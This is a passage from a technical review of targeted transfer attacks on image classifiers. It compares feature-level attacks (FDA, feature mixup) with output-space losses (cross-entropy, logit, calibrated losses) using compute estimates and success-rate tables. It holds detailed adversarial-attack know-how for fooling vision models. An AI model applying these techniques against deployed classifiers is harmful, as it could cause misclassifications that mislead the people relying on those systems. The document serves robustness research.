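Zhao and colleagues' position on compute is also somewhat inconsistent. They justify using 300 iterations instead of ten or twenty by arguing that evaluations should not artificially limit an attacker's computing power. By the same reasoning, an attacker should be free to use compute to train classifiers. Their objection about data doesn't have this weakness, because more compute can't supply labelled photographs that the attacker doesn't have, and the output-space attack doesn't need them.

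Zhao and colleagues end by asking for a fuller discussion of the resources attacks need, including training time, attack time, hardware and data. The papers on FDA and its critics still give no measured training time for the auxiliary classifiers, so the dispute relies on qualitative descriptions and on estimates like the ones above.

### Sharing the work between classes

Training 5,000 classifiers separately repeats much of the same computation. Inkawhich and colleagues do not say whether they shared any computation between classifiers, so 2,000 passes over ImageNet is an upper estimate for their method.

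The simplest way to reduce the computation is to read all five layers from the same forward pass, which cuts the 2,000 passes to 400. If photographs of each class also serve as counterexamples for the other 999, the surrogate only has to process the 256,000 images that each classifier needs from its own class, and the total falls to 200 passes.

If the training recipe doesn't crop or flip photographs at random, an attacker with enough disk space can run the surrogate over ImageNet once and store the feature maps. The surrogate's weights never change, so each photograph always produces the same map. A map of 1,024 by 14 by 14 takes 0.8 MB, so storing one layer for the whole training set takes about 1 TB, and storing the five layers of ResNet-50 takes about 7 TB.

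After that, training the classifiers themselves takes the most compute, and sharing features doesn't reduce it. Using a single classifier with 1,000 outputs for each layer would reduce it. With the later convolutional design, such a classifier has about 2.5 million parameters, compared with 1.33 billion for 1,000 separate ones. How long it would need to train is unknown, so the table assumes 90 passes, the usual length for training a whole ResNet-50. The table gives all compute as equivalent forward passes over ImageNet for five layers of that network.

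| Arrangement | Classifiers | Surrogate's passes | Cost of training the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5,000 | 2,000 | 340 |
| Shared forward passes | 5,000 | 200 | 340 |
| Stored feature maps | 5,000 | 1 | 340 |
| One 1,000-way classifier per layer | 5 | 90 | about 80 |

By this estimate, sharing forward passes removes about three-quarters of the total compute, and a 1,000-way classifier removes more than nine-tenths. It would not help an attacker who wants one class, since five binary classifiers need only two passes. But with it, the all-class case, which the critics object to, would take less compute than training the surrogate.

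The attack might not work as well, though. Two layers of 128 filters might be too small to separate 1,000 classes, and a larger classifier would reduce the saving. With a softmax over the outputs, raising the target class's probability would also lower the true class's, which FDA otherwise needs a second classifier to do. Separate sigmoid outputs would keep the original objective, but each would have about 999 negative examples for every positive one, so training would have to give the positives more weight.

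A shared classifier might also give a better direction for the attack. Most of the counterexamples used to train a binary classifier for one breed of dog aren't dogs, so the classifier can do fairly well by recognising dogs in general. A 1,000-way classifier has to tell the breeds apart. FDA often makes the victim model misclassify an image as something other than the target class, so sharper distinctions between similar classes could help, but this is speculation.

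No published attack appears to have replaced FDA's binary classifiers with one 1,000-way classifier per layer. The closest work is by Naseer and colleagues, who reused a vision transformer's final classifier at every block. This is possible because the class token has the same size at each block. In ResNet-50, the final classifier takes 2,048 channels but the 12th block produces 1,024, so reusing the classifier there would require an adapter.

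Naseer and colleagues trained an adapter of this kind for each block. Each adapter arranges the block's 196 patch vectors in a 14 by 14 grid, runs a convolutional block over them and averages the result. A small network adjusts the class token separately, and the final classifier receives the two combined. A transformer with twelve blocks needs twelve adapters for all 1,000 classes, whereas FDA's scheme would need 12,000 classifiers. Naseer and colleagues' attacks were untargeted, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether a shared classifier gives as good a direction towards each target class as separate classifiers do.

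## Losses on the output, and how they compare with feature losses

Whether FDA's training is worthwhile depends on how well attacks on the output work without it. Inkawhich and colleagues compared FDA with output-space attacks that ran for ten iterations. These attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time when there were 1,000 possible target classes. Later researchers raised the rate above 70% for one of the same pairs of networks by changing the loss, running the attack for longer and altering the input image at each step.

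### Cross-entropy and the logit loss

Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for target class $t$ is

$$-\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \ne t)$$

A step that lowers the loss therefore pushes the target's logit up with strength $1-p_t$ and the logit of each other class $j$ down with strength $p_j$. Because the probabilities sum to one, the upward push equals the sum of the downward pushes.

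Zhao and colleagues replaced this with the logit loss, $-z_t$. Its derivative is always −1 with respect to the target's logit and 0 with respect to the others.

Suppose that 999 rival classes have equal logits and the target's logit is $m$ higher. Then

$$1 - p_t = \frac{999}{e^m + 999}$$

The cross-entropy gradient on the target's logit is 0.87 when that logit has a lead of 5, about 0.04 when the lead is 10, and about 0.0003 when it is 15. With the logit loss, the gradient is 1 whatever the lead.

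Maosen Li, Cheng Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, blamed this shrinking gradient for the poor transfer of cross-entropy attacks. Zhao and colleagues adopted this explanation and argued that the attack stops improving once $p_t$ gets close to 1. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), on aerial and satellite images, still uses the logit loss for this reason and adds a penalty on fine-grained noise.

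### Size or direction

The explanation does not account for the momentum loop, which normalises every gradient and so discards its size. A gradient 3,000 times smaller produces the same step.

To see what is left, separate the size of the cross-entropy gradient from its direction:

$$\nabla_{x'}(-\log p_t) = -(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla_{x'} z_t - \sum_{j \ne t} w_j \nabla_{x'} z_j\Big], \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

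The weights $w_j$ sum to one. The factor $1-p_t$ vanishes as $p_t$ approaches one, but normalisation removes it. The logit loss has the gradient $-\nabla_{x'} z_t$, so after normalisation the two losses differ only in that cross-entropy subtracts the weighted average of the rival logits' gradients from the target logit's gradient.

In the example with 999 equal rivals, each rival's gradient has a weight of 1/999. These gradients average to nearly zero if the class weights in the surrogate's last layer sum to about zero. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) assumes they do for ImageNet networks. Attacks using the two losses would then take almost the same steps, even with a lead of 15. So the example shows that the gradient shrinks, but not why the attacks differ.

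In practice, rival classes have unequal logits. Cross-entropy gives a rival 148 times the weight of another whose logit is 5 lower, so it mostly pushes down the few rivals with the highest surrogate logits for the altered image. These may not be the rivals with the highest logits on the victim.

Zhao and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, though they did not design it to. They tried the loss that Carlini and Wagner introduced for white-box attacks, which is the highest rival logit minus the target's logit, cut off once the target's lead reaches a constant $K$. Until then, its gradient on the target's logit stays at full strength, but the loss also pushes down the closest rival. It did consistently worse than the logit loss, and early in the attack it did worse even than cross-entropy. Removing $K$, so that the push never stops, did no better than a well-chosen $K$. An earlier version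 of the paper put the shortfall at 20% on average with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit, an explanation based on the gradient's direction rather than its size.

Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 images during cross-entropy attacks on ResNet-50. The target's logit rose quickly for a few iterations, and its lead over the highest logits among the other classes levelled off at around 10. After that, the target's logit and those of the other classes fell together. Because every step has a fixed length, the attack kept moving the image as fast as before, but in directions that lowered the target's logit while preserving its lead.

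Weng and colleagues also blame the vanishing gradient, but part of their own analysis undermines this explanation. They show that dividing all the logits by a large constant $T$ before the softmax makes the cross-entropy gradient about $1/T$ times that of the logit loss, and argue that the two attacks should behave alike because they use only the gradient's sign. With $T = 50$, the attacks have similar success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, at 72.7% and 71.8%. But if scaling the gradient by 1/50 makes no difference because only its sign is used, the factor $1-p_t$ shouldn't make much difference either.

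Gradient size can still matter, for example if an implementation adds raw gradients to the running total, because the large early gradients would then outweigh the small later ones. The update rule that Zhao and colleagues give, however, normalises the gradients.

Rounding can also distort very small gradients. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), which is about training one network to imitate another, gives an example with gradient entries below $10^{-7}$. The standard calculation makes one entry almost three times too small and gives another the wrong sign. In the example with equal rivals, the target's entry would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic at a lead of about 24. Cross-entropy attacks that level off at a lead near 10 are well below that.

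The last is a sum of several losses, where the relative sizes of the gradients decide the direction. Wei and colleagues added a term that makes the features of a cropped piece of the image resemble those of the whole. It improved the logit loss only slightly, which they attribute to the logit growing without limit while the similarity can't exceed 1. But the step depends only on the gradients of the losses, not their values. A more likely reason is that the gradient of the logit loss doesn't shrink, whereas that of cross-entropy does, which lets the second term dominate.

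### The Poincaré-triplet loss

Maosen Li and colleagues tried to cure the shrinking gradient with a distance that grows steeply near its target. The Poincaré distance applies to points inside a ball of radius 1 and becomes infinite at the edge. As Zhao and colleagues present it, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{Po}} = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|_2^2}{(1-\|u\|_2^2)(1-\|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the vector of logits divided by its norm. The norm can't be Euclidean, because then $1-\|u\|_2^2$ would be zero. The vector $v$ has 0.99999 for the target class and 0 for every other class, so it lies just inside the edge of the ball. The gradient grows as $u$ approaches $v$.

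A second term, the triplet loss, compares the target class with the true class $y$. With one-hot labels it reduces to

$$L_{\mathrm{Trip}} = \left[\frac{|z_y| - |z_t|}{\|z\|_2} + \gamma\right]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The term pushes the image away from the true class until the target's logit is larger by a set share of the length of the whole logit vector.

The sign step fixes the size of each step, so it cancels the growth of the gradient just as it cancels the shrinkage. This casts doubt on the criticism by Zhao and colleagues that the growing gradient makes the steps too large and causes the attack to overshoot. Any advantage or disadvantage of the loss must come mainly from the direction of its gradient, which is unusual. Because $v$ is zero for all the rival classes, the Poincaré term is smallest when their logits are zero, so it can push a strongly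 negative logit up.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded 54.7% of the time with the combined loss, compared with 42.6% with cross-entropy. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the combined loss did worse than cross-entropy, with a success rate of 14.7% compared with 19.4%.

### Calibrated cross-entropy

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits to try to keep the target's lead over its rivals growing. Their simplest method divides every logit by a temperature $T$, which changes each rival's weight in the direction formula from a multiple of $e^{z_j}$ to a multiple of $e^{z_j/T}$. If one rival's logit is 5 higher than another's, its weight is 148 times as large without rescaling, but 2.7 times as large at $T=5$. Raising the temperature spreads the downward push over more classes. At very high temperatures, the downward push cancels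 out and only the push on the target remains.

They used the same 1,000 images and settings as Zhao and colleagues, and averaged five runs. These are the targeted success rates after 300 iterations:

| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $T=0.5$ | 19.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=1$ | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
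| Cross-entropy, $T=2$ | 67.7% | 36.1% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=5$ | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=10$ | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=20$ | 74.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% |

Ordinary cross-entropy is the row with $T=1$. With ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, it does worse than the logit loss, but changing only the temperature $T$ puts it a few points ahead. For these two surrogates, a mild push against many rival classes therefore works better than a strong push against the nearest ones or no push at all. With VGG-16, the logit loss is about as good as any temperature.

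Since the best temperature depends on the surrogate, Weng and colleagues also tried setting it automatically. Margin calibration divides the logits by the gap between the two highest. Once the target class is on top, its rescaled lead over the runner-up is always 1, so $p_t$ cannot exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. This method needs no tuning and scored 76.5%, 47.2% and 14.5% on the three pairs in the table, close to the best result for each.

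Weng, Luo and Li returned to the problem a year later. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports that the spread of the logits differs between networks, which may be why they need different temperatures. The first remedy they tried was to subtract the mean logit and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$ times a temperature. The mean cancels in the softmax, so only the division counts. The results beat the logit loss but not the earlier calibrations, because $\sigma$ grows during the attack and flattens the probabilities too much. Their final version divides the logits by

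$$C = \frac{z_{\max} - \mu}{\sigma\, T}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean logit. A growing $\sigma$ now sharpens the probabilities, while a growing lead over the mean flattens them. Weng, Luo and Li report that this version does better than the other calibrations.

If the gradient treats the divisor as a constant, margin calibration and normalised calibration both act as temperatures that vary with the image and the step. The temperature controls how widely the push against the rival classes is spread. It also changes the gradient's overall size, but the attack loop ignores that.

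### The classifiers the attacker already has

The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit from the final feature vector $\phi(x)$ by a fixed linear formula:

$$z_t = w_t \cdot \phi(x) + b_t$$

The attacker's surrogate already has a weight vector $w_t$ and a constant $b_t$ for every class. So the logit loss is also a feature-space loss, applied at the last layer, with these weights used in place of auxiliary classifiers. ResNet-50 has about two million of these parameters for all 1,000 classes, and the attacker doesn't have to train them.

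The gradient of the logit loss with respect to $\phi$ is $-w_t$ for every image, so the attack always pushes the final features in the same direction, much as Huang and colleagues' intermediate-level attack does in an earlier layer. In ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, $\phi$ is the average of the last feature map over all positions, so the loss also ignores where a feature appears. The linear kernel of Gao and colleagues also ignores position, but it pulls the channel averages towards those of a single photograph, whereas the weights $w_t$ reflect all the training photographs of the target class.

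FDA and output-space losses differ less than they first appear to, because both push features in a direction given by a trained classifier. FDA uses a nonlinear classifier at a middle layer, trained after the network to separate one class from the rest. The logit loss uses the network's own last layer, a linear classifier learned together with the features.

A third calibration by Weng and colleagues works on these features directly. It maximises the cosine of the angle between $\phi(x')$ and $w_t$, so increasing the features' length no longer helps. It reached 77.2% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and 82.4% when combined with $T=5$. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it reached only 0.5% on DenseNet-121, which Weng and colleagues could not explain.

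The logit loss succeeds on the output, yet attacks from the last layers transferred poorly in the layer sweeps. Those attacks ran for ten iterations, so the sweeps do not show which layer would be best after 300.

### Success against the number of iterations

In the main tests by Zhao and colleagues, with the official target classes supplied with the images and a budget of 16/255, all the attacks combined momentum, input diversity and translation smoothing with a small kernel. Every step changed each pixel value by 2/255, and other step sizes made little difference. These are the targeted success rates after 20, 100 and 300 iterations:

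| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Poincaré-triplet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4% | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7% | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1% | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7% | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2% |
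| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9% | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3% | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3% |

On the first pair, the three losses are within 3 points of each other after 20 iterations, but the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 30 points after 300. Researchers who stopped at 20 iterations could easily have concluded that the choice of loss hardly matters.

Cross-entropy and the logit loss did equally well on the surrogate, but on the victim the logit loss gave the target class much higher confidence and a higher rank.

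More iterations help only with input diversity. Zhao and colleagues also ran cross-entropy with each of the three additions alone, for up to 300 iterations. Input diversity alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or translation smoothing alone barely improved on the basic attack's poor results. The researchers suggest that momentum steadies the direction of the steps without aiming them more accurately at the target class.

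This qualifies the paper's main message, that researchers overlooked output-space attacks because they stopped them too early. Running the attacks longer would have helped little without input diversity.

The logit loss has little advantage over cross-entropy when the surrogates closely resemble the victim. Zhao and colleagues attacked a group of networks and tested the images on a network outside the group, whose architecture resembled some of those in it. After 100 iterations, the average success rate was 87.7% for cross-entropy, 88.1% for the logit loss and 84.4% for the Poincaré-triplet loss. After 20 iterations, the Poincaré-triplet loss had been ahead of cross-entropy, by 56.8% to 51.6%. When no network in the group had an architecture similar to the victim's, the logit loss was clearly ahead. Both results make sense if cross-entropy does worse because it pushes down classes that compete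 with the target only in the surrogate, since similar networks probably share their closest competing classes. But attacking a group may also delay the point at which cross-entropy saturates, so this is not the only possible explanation.

The target's rank in the predictions for the original image also matters for output-space losses. Cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images when the target was the second-ranked class and on 25.1% when it was the last-ranked. The logit loss's success rate fell less, from 83.8% to 52.8%.

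Weng and colleagues repeated this test from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Their figures for the logit loss agree with the earlier ones to within two points, but they report only 77.4% for cross-entropy at rank 2 and 7.0% at the last rank, so cross-entropy no longer wins on easy targets. The cross-entropy figures are hard to reconcile with their own main results for the same pair of models, which use the official targets. The logit loss reached 71.8% in the main results and 71.5% at rank 500 in the rank test, which suggests that the official targets are about as hard as classes in the middle of the ranking. Cross-entropy, however, reached 42.7% in the main results but only 23.7% at rank 500.

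In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues made one perturbation per target class, starting from a plain grey image, and added each to all 1,000 photographs. VGG-16 classified 65.9% of the resulting images as the target class with the logit loss and 20.1% with cross-entropy. On ResNet-50 the rates were 22.8% and 9.2%. The logit loss therefore seems to create a pattern of the target class that depends less on what the photograph shows.

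### FDA against output-space losses

Zhao and colleagues compared their attacks directly with FDA only in the setting that starts from random noise and sets no perturbation budget. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and each of 4,000 images had a random target class. According to an earlier version of the paper, all attacks ran for 200 iterations. They left out momentum, which Inkawhich and colleagues had found harmful in this setting. The first two rows of the table are results published by Inkawhich and colleagues.

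| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent on cross-entropy | 10.1% | – |
| FDA, four layers plus cross-entropy | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy with input diversity | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Poincaré-triplet with input diversity | 88.1% | 67.8% |
| Logit with input diversity | 84.1% | 74.2% |

Cross-entropy has two results, 10.1% and 69.3%. Both runs used the same number of iterations, so the increase didn't come from running longer. The second version added input diversity and translation smoothing. Smoothing does little by itself, so input diversity probably explains most of the increase, though different network weights may explain some of it. The second version also scored higher than the attack that uses auxiliary classifiers at four layers.

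However, the comparison is uneven because FDA was run without input diversity. It shows that an attacker can match FDA's published results without training anything, but how well FDA would perform with input diversity remains unknown. An attack without a perturbation budget also differs from the usual task. Zhao and colleagues' images contain shapes recognisable as the target class, which a budget of 16/255 would mostly rule out.

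For ordinary photographs, the closest thing to a direct comparison is to compare figures from separate papers. All the attacks below had a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Iterations | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, momentum only | 10 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Cross-entropy, with input diversity | 20 | 26.9% | 13.1% |
| Cross-entropy, with input diversity | 300 | 42.6% | 19.4% |
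| Logit, with input diversity | 300 | 72.5% | 43.7% |
| FDA, one layer | 10 | 19.4% | 20.4% |
| FDA, five layers plus cross-entropy | 10 | 57.9% | 50.1% |

Single-layer FDA beat cross-entropy mostly because the baseline was weak. With ResNet-50 as the source model, cross-entropy with input diversity overtakes single-layer FDA within 20 iterations. With DenseNet-121 as the source, cross-entropy needs 300 iterations to come within a percentage point of it, but the logit loss is more than twice as successful.

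The case for the five-layer version of FDA is stronger. With ResNet-50 as the source, it led the published baseline by 55 points. A well-run cross-entropy attack makes up 40 of those points, and the logit loss beats five-layer FDA by 15. With DenseNet-121 as the source, five-layer FDA led the baseline by 48 points, of which cross-entropy makes up 17 and the logit loss 41. Five-layer FDA from DenseNet-121 still beat the best output-space result of Zhao and colleagues by 6 points, despite running for only ten iterations without input diversity. The two groups used different images and perhaps different network weights, and single-layer FDA itself varied by up to 10 points between its two papers, so the set-up could easily explain the 6-point gap.

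Most of FDA's published lead therefore comes from baselines that lacked input diversity and, to a lesser extent, stopped early. The auxiliary classifiers may still contribute, because FDA ran under the same restrictions. A matched test would give FDA and the logit loss the same photographs, network weights, budget and input diversity, and run both for 300 iterations. It should also include FDA with the logit loss in place of its cross-entropy term. None of the comparisons described here does this.

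Experiments with other feature-space methods suggest that features can still help after a long output-space attack. Zeng and colleagues took images from a finished cross-entropy attack and refined them using an intermediate layer, without auxiliary classifiers. The best of three refinements raised the success rate from 44.9% to 66.3% for transfer between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and from 11.3% to 50.3% between DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. Refining images from a logit-loss attack helped much less on the first pair, by about ten percent, but almost doubled the success rate between ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. A better output-space loss seems to provide some of the same benefit as features, and more of it when the two networks are similar.

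### Benchmarks with equal settings

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the broadest attempt to rerun old attacks under equal settings. The targeted-attack losses it covers are the Poincaré-triplet, logit and margin losses and two methods that use intermediate features. It leaves out FDA, so its results can't show whether auxiliary classifiers are worth training.

Using the same settings for every loss can also favour some losses over others. The benchmark runs each loss with momentum alone unless the method changes the optimisation procedure. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum without input diversity gives poor targeted transfer, so these settings probably suit the output-space losses badly. One of the two feature methods randomly mixes in features from other images, which adds variety even without input diversity. This difference may partly explain why the benchmark found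 that feature-based methods transfer better than attacks on logits.

Its separate tests show that the choice of input transformation matters a lot. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the targeted success rate on VGG-16 ranged from 6.2% to 80.5% across nine methods. Learn to Transform, which searches for a good combination of transformations at each iteration, had the highest rate. Although it was designed for untargeted attacks, it averaged 56.6% over all the tested models, compared with 41.3% for the Everywhere Attack, which Wang and colleagues single out as the best of the methods designed for targeted attacks.

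Weng and colleagues report similar results with the loss held fixed. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, the logit loss reached 13.9% with ordinary resizing and padding, and 71.1% when the attack instead rendered the image on the surface of random three-dimensional objects at each step. Replacing the logit loss with cross-entropy at $T=5$ then added 8 points. VGG-16 had been a poor surrogate in every earlier test, including those of FDA, and a better input transformation improved its transfer more than any of the losses did.

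## Using features without auxiliary classifiers

Changing the input at random helps because it stops a perturbation from relying on the quirks of one network. Several later methods use features for the same purpose. They keep an output-space loss, usually the logit loss, which uses the surrogate's own last layer to aim for the target class, so the attacker doesn't have to train a model for each class.

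These methods extend an existing attack and get most of their strength from it. *TA feature FT* (Zeng, Chen and Peng, 2024), the code page for one of these methods, therefore recommends comparing the extended attack only with the same attack without the extension.

### Self-universality

Wei and colleagues started by observing how well targeted perturbations made for one photograph work on others. They made perturbations on DenseNet-121 with two attacks, a basic iterative attack and one that adds momentum, input diversity and translation smoothing. They then added each perturbation to all the other photographs. The perturbations from the second attack, which also transfers better between networks, pushed more of these photographs into the target class. Because this compares only two attacks, it at best suggests a link between transfer across photographs and transfer across networks.

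Optimising one perturbation on many photographs would need extra data, so the method uses pieces of a single photograph instead. Each iteration has three steps.

1. Cropping: cut a random piece covering a tenth of the original photograph $x$ and enlarge it to full size, giving $x_c$.
2. Adding: add the current perturbation $\delta$ to both $x$ and $x_c$.
3. Comparing: run both images through the surrogate and compute the loss

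$$J(x+\delta, y^*) + J(x_c+\delta, y^*) - \lambda \cos\big(f_L(x+\delta),\, f_L(x_c+\delta)\big)$$

The first two terms push both images towards the target class. The third, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.001, rewards similar feature maps and doesn't use a class label. Because the crop comes from the unaltered photograph, the two inputs often have little in common except the perturbation. The perturbation can make their features similar by dominating both.

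Whether the crop shows the object hardly matters. For transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, crops from the centre, where the object usually is, gave a success rate of 33.0%, and crops from the corners gave 33.6%. Crops from anywhere in the image gave 39.4%, while random noise in place of the crop gave 3.1%.

The table shows targeted success rates after 20, 100 and 300 iterations, with and without self-universality (SU).

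| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy + SU | Logit | Logit + SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 27.1 / 39.7 / 44.3% | 6.2 / 27.8 / 54.2% | 30.4 / 64.4 / 71.8% | 23.8 / 63.9 / 75.5% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 12.9 / 16.7 / 18.4% | 2.6 / 17.6 / 39.4% | 16.1 / 39.3 / 43.7% | 12.8 / 42.9 / 50.2% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.4 / 2.9% | 0.2 / 1.4 / 5.0% | 1.1 / 3.3 / 5.0% | 0.5 / 3.8 / 7.4% |

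Self-universality does worse than the plain attack on all three pairs after 20 iterations and better on all three after 300. It also processes two images per iteration, so 100 iterations take about as much computation as 200 of the plain attack. With the logit loss from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 200 plain iterations should give between 64.4% and 71.8%, compared with 63.9% for 100 iterations with self-universality. The addition therefore helps mainly when the attacker can run many iterations.

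Most of the gain comes from the feature term. With cross-entropy, the success rate averaged over the victims of four surrogates was 9.8% for the plain attack, 10.9% with the crop alone and 15.6% with both the crop and the feature term.

### Mixing in the features of clean images

*Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) disturbs the surrogate's features during the attack. A perturbation optimised on an undisturbed surrogate may rely on a few features that the victim barely uses. If those features are repeatedly disturbed, the perturbation has to rely on others as well.

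In their method, Clean Feature Mixup, the attacker first runs a batch of unaltered photographs through the surrogate and stores the feature maps of its deeper layers. During the attack, each of these layers has a one in ten chance of mixing stored features into the current ones at every forward pass:

$$f'_L = (1-\alpha)\, f_L(x') + \alpha\, f_L(x_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is a random photograph from the batch, possibly the unaltered version of the image under attack. The share $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 0.75, drawn separately for each channel. If a channel has an activation of 8 in the altered image and 2 in the stored one, a share of 0.5 reduces the activation to 5. In a network with 50 such layers, each pass disturbs about five, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the best layer.

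Byun and colleagues describe the interference as competition. The image's clean features pull the prediction back towards its true class, and those of another photograph pull it towards a third class. The logit loss has to raise the target's score despite both.

Their tests support the first half of this account better than the second. With a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack averaged 41.0% success against ten hard-to-fool victims without mixing, 55.7% when it mixed in only the image's own clean features, and 61.9% when it also used other photographs. About 70% of the gain was therefore possible without a second photograph. Mixing in features from other images under attack, instead of clean ones, still gave 59.2%, so clean features matter less than the method's name suggests.

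The method adds one forward pass to the whole attack, plus the mixing. On a Titan Xp card with ResNet-50, the time per image rose from 3.29 to 3.72 seconds. Byun and colleagues ran their method for 299 iterations instead of 300 to make up for the extra pass.

### Choosing better noise

Two later methods change what the attack mixes in. Weng and colleagues remove part of the clean features first. They write a clean feature map as a matrix $X$ with one row per channel and one column per position, and split it by singular value decomposition into a sum of simple patterns. They then subtract the strongest pattern,

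$$X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

where $s_1$ is the largest singular value and $u_1$ and $v_1$ are its singular vectors. Earlier work had found that this pattern contributes most to a network's prediction. Weng and colleagues argue that removing it makes the added features less specific to the surrogate. This fits awkwardly with the competition account, because the subtraction should also weaken the pull towards the true class.

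Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, keep the clean features and add noise that the attack learns as it runs. Each deeper layer has its own noise array $\Delta_L$, which changes the features to

$$\bar f_L = f_L + \beta\, \|f_L\|\, \frac{\Delta_L}{\|\Delta_L\|}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, the noise is 1% as long as the feature vector. Each iteration updates the image to lower the loss and the noise to raise it, so the noise is adapted to obstruct this particular attack. Because solving for the best noise at every iteration would be slow, Liang and colleagues carry the noise over from the previous iteration and update it by one step in about a tenth of the layers. A single backward pass gives both gradients.

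Liang and colleagues call the clean features crucial to the method's success, and the learned noise doesn't replace them. But when they mixed clean features into every deeper layer at once, the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 3.8% and the attack almost never worked. With learned noise alone at every layer, accuracy stayed at 65.3%.

All the attacks in the next table use the logit loss for 300 iterations with a budget of 16/255, along with momentum, translation smoothing and a form of input diversity that shrinks the padded image back to its original size. The published averages over ten convolutional networks include the surrogate, on which nearly every image succeeds, so the table averages only the other nine. The timings are for ResNet-50 on an NVIDIA 3090.

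| Addition | ResNet-50 → 9 convolutional | ResNet-50 → 5 transformers | Inception-v3 → 9 convolutional | Inception-v3 → 5 transformers | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 0.7% | 1.23 |
| Self-universality | 48.5% | 6.9% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 2.21 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 72.0% | 21.8% | 32.9% | 9.0% | 1.39 |
| Truncated mixing | 72.9% | 22.6% | 34.7% | 11.7% | – |
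| Feature Tuning Mixup | 75.1% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 11.4% | 1.54 |
| Feature Tuning Mixup, two copies | 77.4% | 29.8% | 46.2% | 15.3% | 2.92 |

Clean Feature Mixup makes by far the largest difference, adding 28 points on convolutional victims for both surrogates with much less computation than self-universality. Truncation adds less than 2 points on these victims, and learned noise adds 3 to 4. The method in the last row runs two copies of the surrogate, each with its own noise, and takes about twice as long. Liang and colleagues found that two such copies did better than five copies with Clean Feature Mixup.

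When ResNet-50 is the surrogate, a better loss helps more than truncation does. Replacing the logit loss with Weng and colleagues' normalised calibration raised the success rate of truncated mixing from 72.9% to 78.5% on the nine convolutional victims. The replacement made no difference when Inception-v3 was the surrogate.

The averages for transformers combine very different success rates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Clean Feature Mixup raised the success rate from 13% to 46% on LeViT, a transformer that borrows from convolutional designs, but only from 0.7% to 4.3% on the original vision transformer, ViT. Feature Tuning Mixup reached 5.9% on ViT, and 14.5% when Inception-v3 was added as a second surrogate.

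Truncation helps more against networks trained to resist transfer. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues attacked three networks trained as a group to avoid sharing weaknesses. Clean Feature Mixup raised the success rate from 14.9% to 59.3%, and truncated mixing raised it to 69.9%.

For single pairs, Clean Feature Mixup reached 90.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 83.9% in the other direction, far above the published results of five-layer FDA. Much of this gap doesn't come from mixing, because the attack without it already scored 81.3% and 55.7%. Liang and colleagues excluded methods that need training data from their comparison, so it doesn't show whether auxiliary classifiers would improve an attack that uses mixing.

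### Fine-tuning a finished attack

Feature mixing runs throughout the attack, while fine-tuning starts from the finished image of a targeted attack and improves it with a few steps at one intermediate layer. The intermediate-level attack by Huang and colleagues is a fine-tuning method that pushes the features further in the direction an earlier attack moved them. In its targeted version, the class direction comes from that earlier attack.

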